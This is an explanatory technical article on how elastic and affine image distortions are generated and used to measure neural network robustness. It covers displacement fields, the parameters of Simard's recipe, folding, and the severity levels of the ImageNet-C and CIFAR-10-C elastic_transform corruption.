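# Elastic and affine image distortions as tests of neural network robustness

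## Moving pixels and changing pixels: the background

Elastic and affine distortions move the content of an image. An affine distortion rotates, shears, scales or shifts the whole image. An elastic distortion moves each pixel by a small random amount, smoothed so that nearby pixels move together. Computer vision researchers use both to test classifiers, which are programs (today usually neural networks) that give each image one label from a fixed list. The researchers distort the test images and count how often the classifier still labels them correctly. People can easily read a handwritten 7 that leans ten degrees further than usual, but a network trained on ordinary 7s may misread it.

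Researchers used both kinds of distortion early on to make more training data. In *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (1998), LeCun, Bottou and colleagues enlarged a collection of handwritten digits with shifted, scaled, squeezed and sheared copies. Simard, Steinkraus and Platt added elastic distortions in *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* (2003).

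### Values and positions

A computer stores an image as a grid of numbers. A 28 by 28 pixel greyscale image of a digit has 784 numbers, commonly ranging from 0 for black to 255 for white. A colour image needs three such grids, for red, green and blue. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes files that store each 32 by 32 pixel colour image as 3,072 bytes, with the 1,024 red values first, row by row, then the green and then the blue.

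Pixel noise randomly changes the values of pixels in place, while a distortion moves the values to new positions and leaves them roughly unchanged. Even a tiny movement can make a large difference when images are compared pixel by pixel. Suppose a row of six pixels crosses a white pen stroke and has the values 0, 0, 255, 255, 0, 0. Shifting it one pixel to the right gives 0, 0, 0, 255, 255, 0. Two pixels have changed by the full range from black to white, and noise that altered all six equally would have to change each by about 147 to put the row as far from the original in Euclidean distance. A reader would still see the same stroke after the shift, but noise of that strength would nearly hide it. Pixel-by-pixel distance is therefore a poor guide to how much a distortion has changed an image.

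### Displacement fields and affine maps

A displacement field specifies how far and in which direction the image content moves at each pixel. If *x* is the distance in pixels to the right of some origin and *y* is the distance above it, shifts, scalings, shears and rotations can all be written as short formulas.

| Distortion | Content at (x, y) moves by |
|---|---|
| Shift by (a, b) | (a, b), the same everywhere |
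| Scaling by a factor s | ((s − 1)x, (s − 1)y), growing with distance from the origin |
| Horizontal shear of strength k | (ky, 0), growing with height |
| Rotation by an angle θ | (x cos θ − y sin θ − x, x sin θ + y cos θ − y) |

An affine distortion combines any of these in a single linear map plus a shift. Content at the point *p* = (*x*, *y*) goes to

$$p' = A\,p + t, \qquad A=\begin{pmatrix} a_{11} & a_{12}\\ a_{21} & a_{22}\end{pmatrix},\quad t=\begin{pmatrix} t_x\\ t_y\end{pmatrix},$$

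and the displacement is the difference *p′* − *p*, or (*A* − *I*)*p* + *t*, where *I* is the matrix that changes nothing.

Suppose the origin lies at a pixel in the middle of a 28 by 28 digit, and the distortion enlarges the digit by a tenth, slants it to the right and shifts it by two pixels right and one down:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix} 1.1 & 0.2\\ 0 & 1.1\end{pmatrix},\quad t=\begin{pmatrix} 2\\ -1\end{pmatrix}.$$

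Ink near the top of the digit, at (5, 10), moves to (1.1 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 + 2, 1.1 × 10 − 1) = (9.5, 10), which is 4.5 pixels to the right. Ink at the origin moves by (2, −1), and ink at the bottom left, at (−5, −10), moves by (−0.5, −2). The displacement varies from place to place, but six numbers determine it everywhere, and straight lines stay straight. A general displacement field has two free numbers per pixel, or 1,568 for a digit of this size, and can bend a straight stroke into a wavy one. Elastic distortions use this freedom, though smoothing limits it.

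Displacements in pixels also have to be judged relative to the size of the image. Two pixels are 7 per cent of the width of a 28-pixel-wide digit image, but less than 1 per cent of the width of a 224-pixel-wide photograph.

### Reading a value between two pixels

The ink in the example landed at 9.5, halfway between two columns. If a program moved each old value to its new position, some values would fall between grid points, and some pixels would receive several values while others received none. Programs therefore usually work backwards. For each pixel in the new image, they find the corresponding position in the old one and estimate the value there from the surrounding pixels. This is called resampling, and its most common simple form is bilinear interpolation.

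Simard and colleagues give an example of calculating the new image's value at (0, 0), where the displacement is (1.75, −0.5). The program looks up the point (1.75, −0.5) in the old image, which lies inside a square of four pixels. The upper two, at (1, 0) and (2, 0), have grey values 3 and 7. The lower two, at (1, −1) and (2, −1), have 5 and 9. The point is three quarters of the way across, so the upper edge gives 3 + 0.75 × (7 − 3) = 6 and the lower edge gives 5 + 0.75 × (9 − 5) = 8. It is halfway up, so the result is 8 + 0.5 × (6 − 8) = 7. Positions outside the old image get a background value such as 0, which is unnoticeable around a white digit on black but leaves dark edges on a photograph.

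The sign of a displacement field is easy to get wrong. Simard and colleagues describe a field with a horizontal displacement of 1 as shifting every pixel to the right, but in their worked procedure each new pixel takes its value from the right, so the content moves left. This matters for an affine distortion because a program that looks up each new pixel's value in the original image needs the inverse of the intended map. It matters much less for a random field whose displacements are as likely to point one way as the other.

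Interpolation also blurs the image, because it averages neighbouring pixels. The value 7, for example, is a weighted average of four old values. A white line one pixel wide, shifted sideways by half a pixel, becomes two grey columns with values of about 127. Any test on distorted images is therefore also, to a small degree, a test of robustness to blur.

### The average case and the worst case

A corruption benchmark is a fixed set of altered test images, the same for every model, on which researchers measure average accuracy under each alteration. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, gave the idea its standard form. Let *f* be the classifier, *D* the source of images *x* with labels *y*, and *C* a collection of corruptions *c*, weighted by how often they occur in the world. Corruption robustness is then

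$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[\,\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\big],$$

the share of correct answers, averaged over images and corruptions. Nobody picks the corruption with the classifier in mind.

An adversary does exactly that. Research on adversarial examples looks for the small change that does the most damage to a particular classifier on a particular image. With an added change δ, smaller than a budget *b* in some measure of size, the accuracy that survives is

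$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b}\mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta)=y\}\Big],$$

where **1** equals 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. This formula covers changes to pixel values, but an adversary can search over rotations or displacement fields in the same way.

Average and worst-case accuracy can differ widely. If a classifier reads a digit correctly at 95 of 100 angles, that digit scores 95 per cent for average accuracy and zero for worst-case accuracy. Over the same set of distortions, worst-case accuracy can never exceed average accuracy, but a high average guarantees very little about the worst case. Average accuracy matters more for accidental distortions, such as those from a camera knocked out of alignment, while worst-case accuracy matters more when someone might search for an angle at which the software fails.

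The average has its own weakness, the weighting. Hendrycks and Dietterich define the average by real-world frequency, but the score they report weights every type of corruption equally, and nobody has established that elastic distortion is as common in photographs as fog. Both measures also depend on label preservation, the requirement that a distorted image still shows what its label says. For example, an upside-down 6 looks like a 9, so a classifier that answers "9" has not really made a mistake.

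### The datasets

Much of the work on elastic and affine distortions uses a handful of small image collections.

| Dataset | Training and test images | Size in pixels | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 and 10,000 | 28 × 28, grey | handwritten digits, 10 classes |
| Fashion-MNIST | 60,000 and 10,000 | 28 × 28, grey | clothes, shoes and bags, 10 classes |
| SVHN | 73,257 and 26,032 | 32 × 32, colour | house numbers, 10 classes |
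| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 and 10,000 | 32 × 32, colour | animals and vehicles, 10 classes |
| Tiny ImageNet | 100,000 and 10,000 | 64 × 64, colour | objects and animals, 200 classes |

LeCun and colleagues assembled MNIST from digits written by employees of the US Census Bureau and by high-school students. They scaled each digit to a common size and placed its centre of mass in the middle of the image, so the digits vary little in position. *Fashion-MNIST* (Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf, 2017) introduced a harder replacement in exactly the same format, built from product pictures of the retailer Zalando. A support vector machine (a classical learning method) that reached about 97 per cent accuracy on MNIST reached 89.7 per cent on Fashion-MNIST. SVHN consists of digits cropped from Google Street View, according to Hugging Face, and TensorFlow's catalogue lists 531,131 images beyond the usual split.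 Tiny ImageNet is a shrunken part of ImageNet with 500 training images per class, according to Galilai Group's *Tiny ImageNet* page. The 10,000 test images listed for it in the table are its validation set.

ImageNet has 1,000 classes and, by the count in *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025), 1,281,167 training images. At the usual input size of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, one image holds 192 times as many numbers as an MNIST digit. Smaller datasets remain popular because a researcher can test more than one idea on them in an afternoon. *Machine learning development for quantum computing and neutrino physics* (2026), for example, tests a quantum learning method on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. However, in an early version of the notes to their code, Hendrycks and Dietterich cautioned that progress on corrupted CIFAR-10 images might be much less informative about progress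 on corrupted ImageNet images.

Three of these collections have a well-known corrupted counterpart.

ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich's benchmark, applies 15 types of corruption at five severity levels to the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, producing 3.75 million images. One of the 15, elastic_transform, smoothly displaces pixels. Most of the others are noise, blur, weather effects or image degradation.

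CIFAR-10-C does the same to the CIFAR-10 test set. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) treats the result as 75 conditions of 10,000 images each. Some studies, such as *Random Feature Gaussian Process Attention* (2026), add four extra corruption types that Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied for development and average over all 19.

MNIST-C (Mu and Gilmer, 2019) contains 15 corruptions of the MNIST test set, each at a single strength. Four are affine: shear, scale, rotate and translate. Mu and Gilmer also programmed 16 other candidates, including elastic distortion, but left them out of the benchmark.

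Hendrycks and Dietterich also provide Tiny ImageNet-C. They urge researchers to use the stored files instead of regenerating the corruptions, because a new random draw would give each model a slightly different test.

### Error, corruption error and relative corruption error

The plainest score is the error, the share of images that a classifier gets wrong. Write $E^f_{s,c}$ for the error of classifier *f* on corruption *c* at severity *s*, and $E^f_{\text{clean}}$ for its error on the unaltered images. Some corruptions are much harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide by the errors of a reference model, AlexNet, an influential network of 2012. The corruption error, or CE, is

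$$\mathrm{CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}},$$

usually printed as a percentage, so that AlexNet scores 100 on everything. The mean over the 15 types is the mCE:

$$\mathrm{mCE}^f=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c}\mathrm{CE}^f_c.$$

A lower CE is better, but CE measures a network's error as a percentage of AlexNet's, so a higher CE does not always mean more errors. ResNet-50, a later and widely used network, has a CE of 85 on elastic_transform and 80 on Gaussian noise. OpenMMLab's evaluation software, *mmcls.evaluation.metrics.corruption_error*, lists AlexNet's error as 64.6 per cent for elastic_transform and 88.6 per cent for Gaussian noise. ResNet-50 therefore gets about 55 per cent of the elastically distorted images wrong and about 71 per cent of the noisy ones. Its CE is higher on elastic distortion because it improves on AlexNet less for distorted images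 than for noisy ones.

A network may also do better on distorted images simply because it does better on all images. The relative CE takes the clean error out first:

$$\text{Relative CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E^f_{s,c}-E^f_{\text{clean}}\big)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}-E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\big)},$$

and its mean over the corruptions is the relative mCE. For ResNet-50, with a clean error of 23.9 per cent, elastic_transform adds about 31 percentage points. For AlexNet, which starts from 43.5 per cent, it adds about 21. The relative CE is thus close to 150, and a network that beats AlexNet on the distorted images loses half as much again as AlexNet does when the distortion arrives. The inner brackets matter here. Hendrycks and Dietterich printed the formula without them, and a reader who subtracts the clean error once, after summing, gets about 90 and the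 opposite conclusion. *DFM-X* (2023) prints the brackets, as above.

Papers define mCE differently. Hendrycks and Dietterich remark that "any baseline will do", and *From Code to Field* (2025), a study of diseased mango leaves, divides by the errors of ResNet-101. On MNIST-C, Mu and Gilmer divide by the errors of a plain convolutional network, and they don't sum over severities because each corruption has only one. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) averages the raw errors on CIFAR-10-C but divides by AlexNet's errors on ImageNet-C. *ODF-Net* (2026) also defines mCE on CIFAR-10-C without a divisor, as 100 minus the mean accuracy, and notes that such figures are not comparable with those divided by AlexNet's errors. Under this definition, an mCE of 25 means that a quarter of the answers were wrong, whereas with AlexNet as the divisor it means that the model made a quarter as many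 errors as AlexNet, on average across the corruptions.

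## How elastic and affine distortions are generated

Most elastic distortions in image classification go back to the recipe that Simard and colleagues published in 2003 for making extra training digits. It has four steps:

1. Draw two random numbers for every pixel, each anywhere between −1 and 1 with equal probability. One is the horizontal displacement and the other the vertical.
2. Smooth both grids of numbers with a Gaussian of width σ. Each number gives way to a weighted average of itself and its neighbours, with weights that fall off with distance *d* as exp(−*d*²/2σ²).
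3. Multiply the smoothed numbers by the amplitude α.
4. Resample the image at the displaced positions with bilinear interpolation.

Elastic distortion is meant to imitate variation in handwriting, which Simard and colleagues supposed comes partly from "uncontrolled oscillations of the hand muscles, dampened by inertia". Inertia stops the pen from jumping, so neighbouring bits of ink move together, and the smoothing has the same effect. Their best results on MNIST came with σ = 4 and α = 34, on a grid of 29 by 29 pixels (one more per side than MNIST's 28, so that the layer sizes of their network were whole numbers). The paper is not quite consistent about which σ resembles the movement of a hand. Its description of the example images links σ = 8 to the hand and σ = 4 to "too much variability", although σ = 4 did best in the experiments.

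### What the smoothing width does

Smoothing makes the displacements of nearby pixels similar. The correlation between two displacements falls with the distance *d* between the pixels as exp(−*d*²/4σ²), a formula that *Noise Sharing and Mexican Hat Coupling in a Stochastic Neural Field* (2018) gives for smoothed noise along a line and that also applies to images. At σ = 4, the correlation is 0.98 for adjacent pixels, 0.37 for pixels eight apart, and 0.02 for pixels sixteen apart.

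With a tiny σ, such as the 0.01 in one of Simard's examples, each pixel keeps its own random displacement, so adjacent pixels take their values from unrelated places and the digit breaks up into specks. With a σ of a few pixels, strokes bend but stay connected, as if the digit were drawn on stretched rubber.

Once σ approaches the size of the image, the displacement field curves little across it. The displacement near the centre is roughly a constant, plus a part proportional to the distance *r* from the centre, plus a curved remainder. The constant is a shift, and the constant and proportional parts together are an affine distortion. If the constant part has a typical size of 1, the proportional part has a typical size of *r*/(√2σ) and the curved part about 0.43(*r*/σ)². At the edge of a digit image, 14 pixels from the centre, these sizes are 0.5 and 0.2 for σ = 20. For σ = 100 they are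 0.1 and 0.01, so the distortion is almost entirely a shift.

Some published "elastic" distortions are less elastic than the name suggests. Wong, Gatt and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding data augmentation for classification*, settled on σ = 20 and a displacement of 1.2 pixels for MNIST digits. Apart from effects at the image's edge, these settings produce mostly a shift of about a pixel, with some stretching. The σ at which a distortion becomes nearly affine depends on the size of the image. *Automated Brain Metastases Detection Framework for T1-Weighted Contrast-Enhanced 3D MRI* (2019) describes fields with σ of 5 millimetres or more as almost affine for small regions cropped from brain scans.

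### How far the pixels move

The typical displacement follows from σ and α. A number drawn evenly from the range −1 to 1 has a mean of zero and a variance of 1/3. A weighted average of independent draws, with weights *w*ᵢ, has a variance of ⅓Σ*w*ᵢ². Along a line, the squares of the Gaussian weights add up to about 1/(2σ√π), the variance reduction that *Noise Sharing and Mexican Hat Coupling in a Stochastic Neural Field* derives. A two-dimensional Gaussian is the product of two one-dimensional ones, so an image needs this factor twice:

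$$\text{variance}\;\approx\;\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{1}{2\sigma\sqrt{\pi}}\right)^{2}=\frac{1}{12\pi\sigma^{2}} .$$

Taking the square root and multiplying by α gives the typical displacement along each axis, in the sense of a standard deviation:

$$u_{\text{typ}}\;\approx\;\frac{\alpha}{2\sigma\sqrt{3\pi}}\;\approx\;0.163\,\frac{\alpha}{\sigma}\ \text{pixels}.$$

With Simard's settings, an amplitude of 34 and σ = 4, the typical displacement is 0.163 × 34/4, or about 1.4 pixels both horizontally and vertically, which is nearly 5 per cent of the image's width. The amplitude is much larger than the displacement because smoothing reduces the variance of the random values as much as averaging about 200 independent draws would. Their typical size falls from 0.58 to 0.04.

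The bending depends on the slope of the field, which is the change in displacement from one pixel to the next. Chung (2020), in *Introduction to Random Fields*, gives the variance of the slope as 1/(2σ²) for noise that has been smoothed with a Gaussian and scaled to unit variance. The typical slope is thus

$$s_{\text{typ}}\;\approx\;\frac{u_{\text{typ}}}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\;\approx\;0.115\,\frac{\alpha}{\sigma^{2}} .$$

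For Simard's settings, the slope of the displacement field, meaning the change in displacement from one pixel to the next, is typically about 0.24. Neighbouring pixels in the distorted image therefore typically take their values from points 0.76 or 1.24 pixels apart in the original, instead of 1. Doubling the scaling factor α doubles both the displacement and the slope, while doubling the smoothing width σ halves the displacement and cuts the slope to a quarter. Two distortions can therefore move the ink equally far but bend it by very different amounts.

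Both formulas treat the grid as continuous and endless, so they fail when σ is very small or very large. The displacement formula is almost exact at σ = 1 pixel but about 12 per cent too low at σ = 0.5. Below 0.28 pixels it predicts that smoothing makes the displacements larger, which no weighted average can do. When σ is no longer small compared with the image, the Gaussian extends past the edge for much of the image, and the result depends on how the program fills in the values there. If it uses zeros, the typical displacement falls to 71 per cent of its usual value at the edges and to half at the corners. If it mirrors the random numbers, the typical displacement rises to 141 per cent at the edges and doubles at the corners.

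Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010), in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, avoided most of this by smoothing one large field for many digits at once and padding only its outer margin. But they cut their Gaussian off at 21 by 21 pixels, less than 2σ from the center on either side at their settings, so the formulas describe their fields only roughly.

### The same α in different programs

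The same α can mean different things in different programs or papers. Simard and colleagues mention normalising the field to "a norm of 1" but don't make clear whether they did this before multiplying by 34. If they first scaled each axis so that its squared displacements over the whole image add up to 1, the typical displacement would be 34/29, or 1.2 pixels instead of 1.4. The difference is small at σ = 4 but grows with σ, because normalising undoes the shrinkage from smoothing.

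Later authors normalise the displacement field differently. *Accurate and robust segmentation of neuroanatomy in T1-weighted MRI* (2019) scales the field to a mean displacement of one before multiplying by α, so α is the mean displacement. Wong and colleagues also give α in pixels. An α of 34 would move most of a digit out of the frame under either convention.

Kornia, an image-processing library, measures displacements in units of half the image width. Copying Simard's α into it would therefore make the distortion about 14 times too strong on an image 29 pixels wide. PyTorch's *ElasticTransform* defaults to α = 50 and σ = 5 whatever the image size.

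The range of the random draws can also differ. *Automated Brain Metastases Detection Framework for T1-Weighted Contrast-Enhanced 3D MRI* describes draws between 0 and 1 instead of −1 and 1. Taken literally, this gives an average displacement of α/2 along every axis, because smoothing doesn't remove the mean. With α = 34, the content would always shift 17 pixels the same way along each axis, and the random part of the displacement would be half as large as Simard's. Displacements and slopes are therefore a better basis for comparing results on elastic distortion than values of α.

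### Folding

A new pixel at position *x* takes its value from position *x* + *u*(*x*) in the old image. As *x* increases, the reading position normally increases too. But where the displacement drops by more than one pixel per pixel, that is, where the slope is below −1, the reading position runs backwards. The new image then shows a strip of the old one three times: forwards, mirrored, and forwards again. This is folding. In two dimensions, the field is free of it where

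$$\left(1+\frac{\partial u_x}{\partial x}\right)\left(1+\frac{\partial u_y}{\partial y}\right)-\frac{\partial u_x}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial u_y}{\partial x}\;>\;0 .$$

The left side is the factor by which the map scales a small area, and a negative value means the map also mirrors it.

In Simard's fields the four slopes in this expression are independent and nearly normally distributed. Integrating over them gives the expected share of the image that folds, ½exp(−1/(2*s*²)), where *s* is the typical slope. At σ = 4 and α = 34 this is about 0.01 per cent, or a tenth of a pixel per digit on average, so at most one digit in ten contains a folded pixel. The share rises steeply with α, and doubling α to 68 would fold about 6 per cent of the image.

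The formulas allow several published settings for digits to be compared on a common scale. Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2011), in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs*, used σ = 6 and α = 36 by default and also tried combinations from σ = 4.5 to 7.5 and α = 30 to 42. *Fonts-2-Handwriting* (2019), which generated artificial handwriting from printed digits in five Indic scripts, fixed α at 8 and varied σ, and the images looked realistic when σ was between 1.5 and 2.5.

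| Settings | σ | α | Typical displacement per axis, pixels | Typical slope | Expected folded share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simard and colleagues | 4 | 34 | 1.4 | 0.24 | 0.01% |
| Cireşan and colleagues, 2011, default | 6 | 36 | 1.0 | 0.12 | almost none |
| Cireşan and colleagues, 2011, most bent | 4.5 | 42 | 1.5 | 0.24 | 0.01% |
| Cireşan and colleagues, 2011, least bent | 7.5 | 30 | 0.7 | 0.06 | almost none |
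| *Fonts-2-Handwriting*, lower limit | 1.5 | 8 | 0.9 | 0.41 | 2.5% |
| *Fonts-2-Handwriting*, upper limit | 2.5 | 8 | 0.5 | 0.15 | almost none |

A displacement field without folds can still make a digit unrecognisable. *Complex Wavelet SSIM based Image Data Augmentation* (2020) shows this happening to a 0, 2, 4, 5 and 6 at Simard's σ and α, though with a normalised field, which may have made the distortion stronger. Wong and colleagues found that MNIST digits occasionally became hard to read at displacements of 8 pixels or more, either because a kink spoiled the shape or because an essential part of the digit had moved outside the image. Neither problem is common at small displacements, but whether a digit still matches its label needs to be checked by eye.

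### Two ways to draw an affine distortion

An affine distortion is defined by six numbers, and there are two usual ways to pick them at random. One is to sample familiar quantities, such as angles and scaling factors. Cireşan and colleagues (in both papers) drew an angle between −β and β for either a rotation or a horizontal shear, and separate factors for horizontal and vertical scaling. In 2010 they set β to 15 degrees and let the scaling vary by up to 15 to 20 per cent. They halved β to 7.5 degrees for the digits 1 and 7 because these look alike.

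They combined these affine distortions with elastic ones. At the limits of their ranges, the affine distortions moved ink further than the elastic ones did. Ink 10 pixels above the centre moves 2.7 pixels sideways under a 15-degree shear and 2 pixels up under a 20 per cent enlargement. The elastic distortions (σ from 5 to 6, α from 36 to 38) typically moved ink by only 1.0 to 1.2 pixels per axis.

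Anyone who samples the parts of an affine distortion separately must also choose the order in which to apply them. An example is a rotation of 15 degrees anticlockwise and a horizontal stretch of 20 per cent, applied to two lines from the origin, one ending at (10, 0) and the other at (0, 10).

| Order | (10, 0) goes to | (0, 10) goes to | Angle between the lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stretch, then rotate | (11.6, 3.1) | (−2.6, 9.7) | 90° |
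| Rotate, then stretch | (11.6, 2.6) | (−3.1, 9.7) | 95° |

Rotating a digit and then scaling it by different amounts horizontally and vertically can slant it by five degrees, even when no shear was sampled. The order of operations matters for most combinations of transformations, though not for rotation with equal scaling in both directions. Two programs that sample from identical ranges can therefore produce different distortions if they apply the transformations in different orders.

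The other way is to move three points. A program called *rand elastic distortion* places three corners of a square around the centre of the image, each *h* pixels from it both horizontally and vertically, where *h* is a third of the image's shorter side. It adds a random number between −*a* and *a* to each coordinate and solves for the affine map that takes the old corners to the new ones. The three points give six equations for the six unknowns, and there is exactly one solution because the old points do not lie on a line. The program then applies an elastic distortion to the result.

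A single parameter, *a*, thus controls shift, rotation, scaling and shear together. On a 32-pixel image, *h* is 10. With *a* = 2, the typical result is a rotation of about 3 degrees, a stretch or squeeze of about 8 per cent along each axis and a shift of 0.8 pixels at the centre. The method is convenient, but a user can't cap the rotation at, say, 5 degrees while leaving the scaling free. The distortion is also uneven, because the program draws random displacements for only three corners of the square, and the fourth, whose position depends on those three, typically moves √3 times as far as they do. Once *a* reaches half of *h*, the random displacements can flatten the triangle into a line.

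### Fields from control points

Moving more than three points independently generally requires a map that bends. Ruderman, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2018), in *Pooling is neither necessary nor sufficient for appropriate deformation stability in CNNs*, laid a regular grid of control points over the image and gave each a random displacement. They interpolated the displacements of the pixels in between with a thin-plate spline, which passes through the given values with the least total bending, like a thin metal sheet pinned at those points. An affine map has no bending, so if the random displacements happen to fit one, the spline reproduces it exactly.

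The CIFAR-10 distortions use a grid of 3 by 3 control points, each displaced by up to 2 pixels in each direction, and the ImageNet distortions use 5 by 5 points and up to 10 pixels. The typical displacement per axis at these points is 1.2 pixels on CIFAR-10 (3.6 per cent of the image width) and 5.8 pixels on ImageNet (2.6 per cent). Relative to image width, both are somewhat smaller than in Simard's digits. Both grids are also coarse. If the outer points sit on the border, neighbouring points on CIFAR-10 are about 15 pixels apart and can move at most 4 pixels closer together, so these fields are far from folding.

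*Accurate, Data-Efficient, Unconstrained Text Recognition with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) argues that Simard's method, which draws random numbers for every pixel, works at too fine a level and is likely to distort images unrealistically. The paper instead moves the control points of a coarse grid either horizontally or vertically, but never both, and needs no Gaussian. Its criticism is fair for small σ, but at σ = 4 the Gaussian removes nearly all the fine detail from the random numbers, so they vary about as slowly as a coarse grid would. A more practical difference is that control points let the user set the largest displacement at those points directly in pixels, while with Simard's method the user sets only α and σ and has to work out the displacement from them.

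The symbol σ also means different things in different papers. *Analysis of the performance of U-Net neural networks for the segmentation* (2022) reports σ = 4 pixels for a 3 by 3 grid, where σ is the spread of the displacements at the control points. In Simard's method, σ is the width of the smoothing.

Folding can also happen with control points. *RandomElasticDeformation* in TorchIO, a library for medical images, interpolates with cubic B-splines (smooth curves made of short cubic pieces). It warns when the largest displacement exceeds half the distance between control points, because two neighbours moving towards each other can then swap places. In the library's example, the control points on a brain scan are 51.2 millimetres apart, so the limit is 25.6 millimetres.

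Researchers who need a guarantee against folding treat the random field as a velocity instead of a displacement. They move every point along the smooth field for one unit of time, in many small steps. Each step is too small to cause a fold, so the combined deformation doesn't fold either. The result is a diffeomorphism, a smooth deformation that can be undone. *Domain-randomized deep learning for neuroimage analysis* (2025) recommends this method for avoiding holes and folds in artificial brain images. *Fast Anatomy-Aware Diffeomorphic Augmentation for Brain MRI* (2026) uses it as a baseline, alongside directly interpolated displacements, which have no guarantee against folding. Another family, maximum-entropy deformations, builds the field from sine waves.

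### What else changes in the image

Distorting an image moves its content, but it also leaves some pixels with no corresponding point in the original, removes some of the original content, and slightly blurs nearly all of the image. Any of these changes may cause a classifier to fail.

Border filling is most visible in photographs. Rotating a square image by 15 degrees about its centre leaves 10 per cent of the new image without original content. Filling this area with zeros puts a black triangle in each corner, with sharp edges that no training photograph had. *rand elastic distortion* mirrors the image at its border in the affine step, which hides the seam but may show part of an object twice. Kornia moves any sampling position outside the image to the nearest point on the edge, which smears the outermost pixels outwards. TorchIO keeps the border fixed by default, so its elastic distortions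 leave little to fill, but they also move the middle of the image more than the edges.

Distortion can also crop an image, since whatever moves out of the frame is lost. A two-pixel shift usually removes nothing from an MNIST digit, which fits into a box of 20 by 20 pixels with about 4 pixels of empty margin on each side. The same shift on a CIFAR-10 image removes 2 of its 32 columns, or 6 per cent of the picture.

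Bilinear interpolation blurs an image by an amount that depends on where between two pixels the reading position falls. Averaged over all positions, its effect is a blur about 0.4 pixels wide along each axis. This barely changes broad shapes but weakens fine texture. A pattern of alternating black and white columns loses half its contrast on average, and all of it when the shift is exactly half a pixel. Applying an affine distortion and then an elastic one, with a resampling each time, widens the blur to nearly 0.6 pixels. Combining the two displacements and resampling once would avoid the increase.

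A control with zero net displacement could separate blur and border effects from the movement itself. For a rotation of 15 degrees, one would rotate one copy of each test image by 7.5 degrees twice, and a second copy by 7.5 degrees forwards and then back. Two resamplings blur both copies by a similar amount, but the content of the second copy ends up where it began. Cropping both copies to the central region that never leaves the frame removes the border effects. If the classifier also does badly on the second copy, blur is the cause, and only the remaining gap in accuracy between the two copies is due to rotation.

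Elastic distortions are harder to reverse than affine ones. Subtracting the displacement field does not exactly undo adding it, because the field has a different value where the content has landed. PyTorch's documentation includes a warning about this inexact inverse for bounding boxes. With Simard's settings, distorting an image and then reversing it this way would leave a typical error of about half a pixel per axis, a third of the original displacement. A velocity field makes a better control because running it backwards returns every point to its starting position, apart from small numerical errors.

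## What the severity levels of the standard benchmarks contain

Researchers often test a classifier's robustness to elastic distortion with the elastic_transform images of ImageNet-C, CIFAR-10-C or Tiny ImageNet-C. The code that generates these images applies an affine distortion as well as an elastic one, and the higher severity levels often move the content less than the lower ones.

### What the code does

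YAMLE, a machine learning library, contains a version of Hendrycks and Dietterich's code adapted to variable image sizes. For each image, elastic_transform first moves three corners of a square at random, by up to *a* along each axis, and applies the resulting affine map to the whole image, as *rand elastic distortion* does. It then adds an elastic distortion using Simard's method, with the same displacements for all three colour channels. Both steps mirror the image at its border, so there are no black corners.

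Published descriptions mostly leave out the affine step. Hendrycks and Dietterich write that elastic transformations "stretch or contract small image regions". *Domain Adaptation via Feature Refinement* (2025) refers to "local, non-linear elastic deformations", and *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) lists elastic deformation separately from rotation, shear, translation and scaling. Mu and Gilmer, who adopted the corruption from Hendrycks and Dietterich, describe it as a random affine transformation of "each square patch in the image", but the code uses one square to define a single affine map for the whole image. At several severity levels, the corruption tends to move objects with little local warping, which a reader would not expect from these descriptions.

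Three settings determine the strength of the distortion: α, σ and the largest corner movement *a*. The code gives all three as fractions of the image's width.

| Severity level | CIFAR-10-C: α, σ, *a* | ImageNet-C: α, σ, *a* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0.08 | 2, 0.7, 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.05, 0.2, 0.07 | 2, 0.08, 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.08, 0.06, 0.06 | 0.05, 0.01, 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.1, 0.04, 0.05 | 0.07, 0.01, 0.02 |
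| 5 | 0.1, 0.03, 0.03 | 0.12, 0.01, 0.02 |

*Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile* (2025), a study of models that answer questions about images, lists the same 15 values for ImageNet-C.

### CIFAR-10-C: rougher, not larger

Multiplying the CIFAR-10-C fractions by 32 gives the settings in pixels, and the formula 0.163α/σ then gives the typical elastic displacement per axis. In the affine step, each coordinate of the square's corners moves by a random amount with a standard deviation of *a*/√3, or 0.58*a*. The centre of the image moves less than these corners, and most of the outer part moves more. The root mean square affine displacement over the whole image is about 0.67*a* per axis.

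| Severity level | Largest corner movement | Typical affine displacement | Typical elastic displacement | Both together | Slope of the elastic field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.56 | 1.7 | 0 | 1.7 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.24 | 1.5 | 0.04 | 1.5 | 0.005 |
| 3 | 1.92 | 1.3 | 0.22 | 1.3 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 1.60 | 1.1 | 0.41 | 1.1 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.8 | 0.40 |

All displacements are in pixels per axis. The largest corner movement is a hard limit, but the typical displacements are standard deviations, so the two are not directly comparable.

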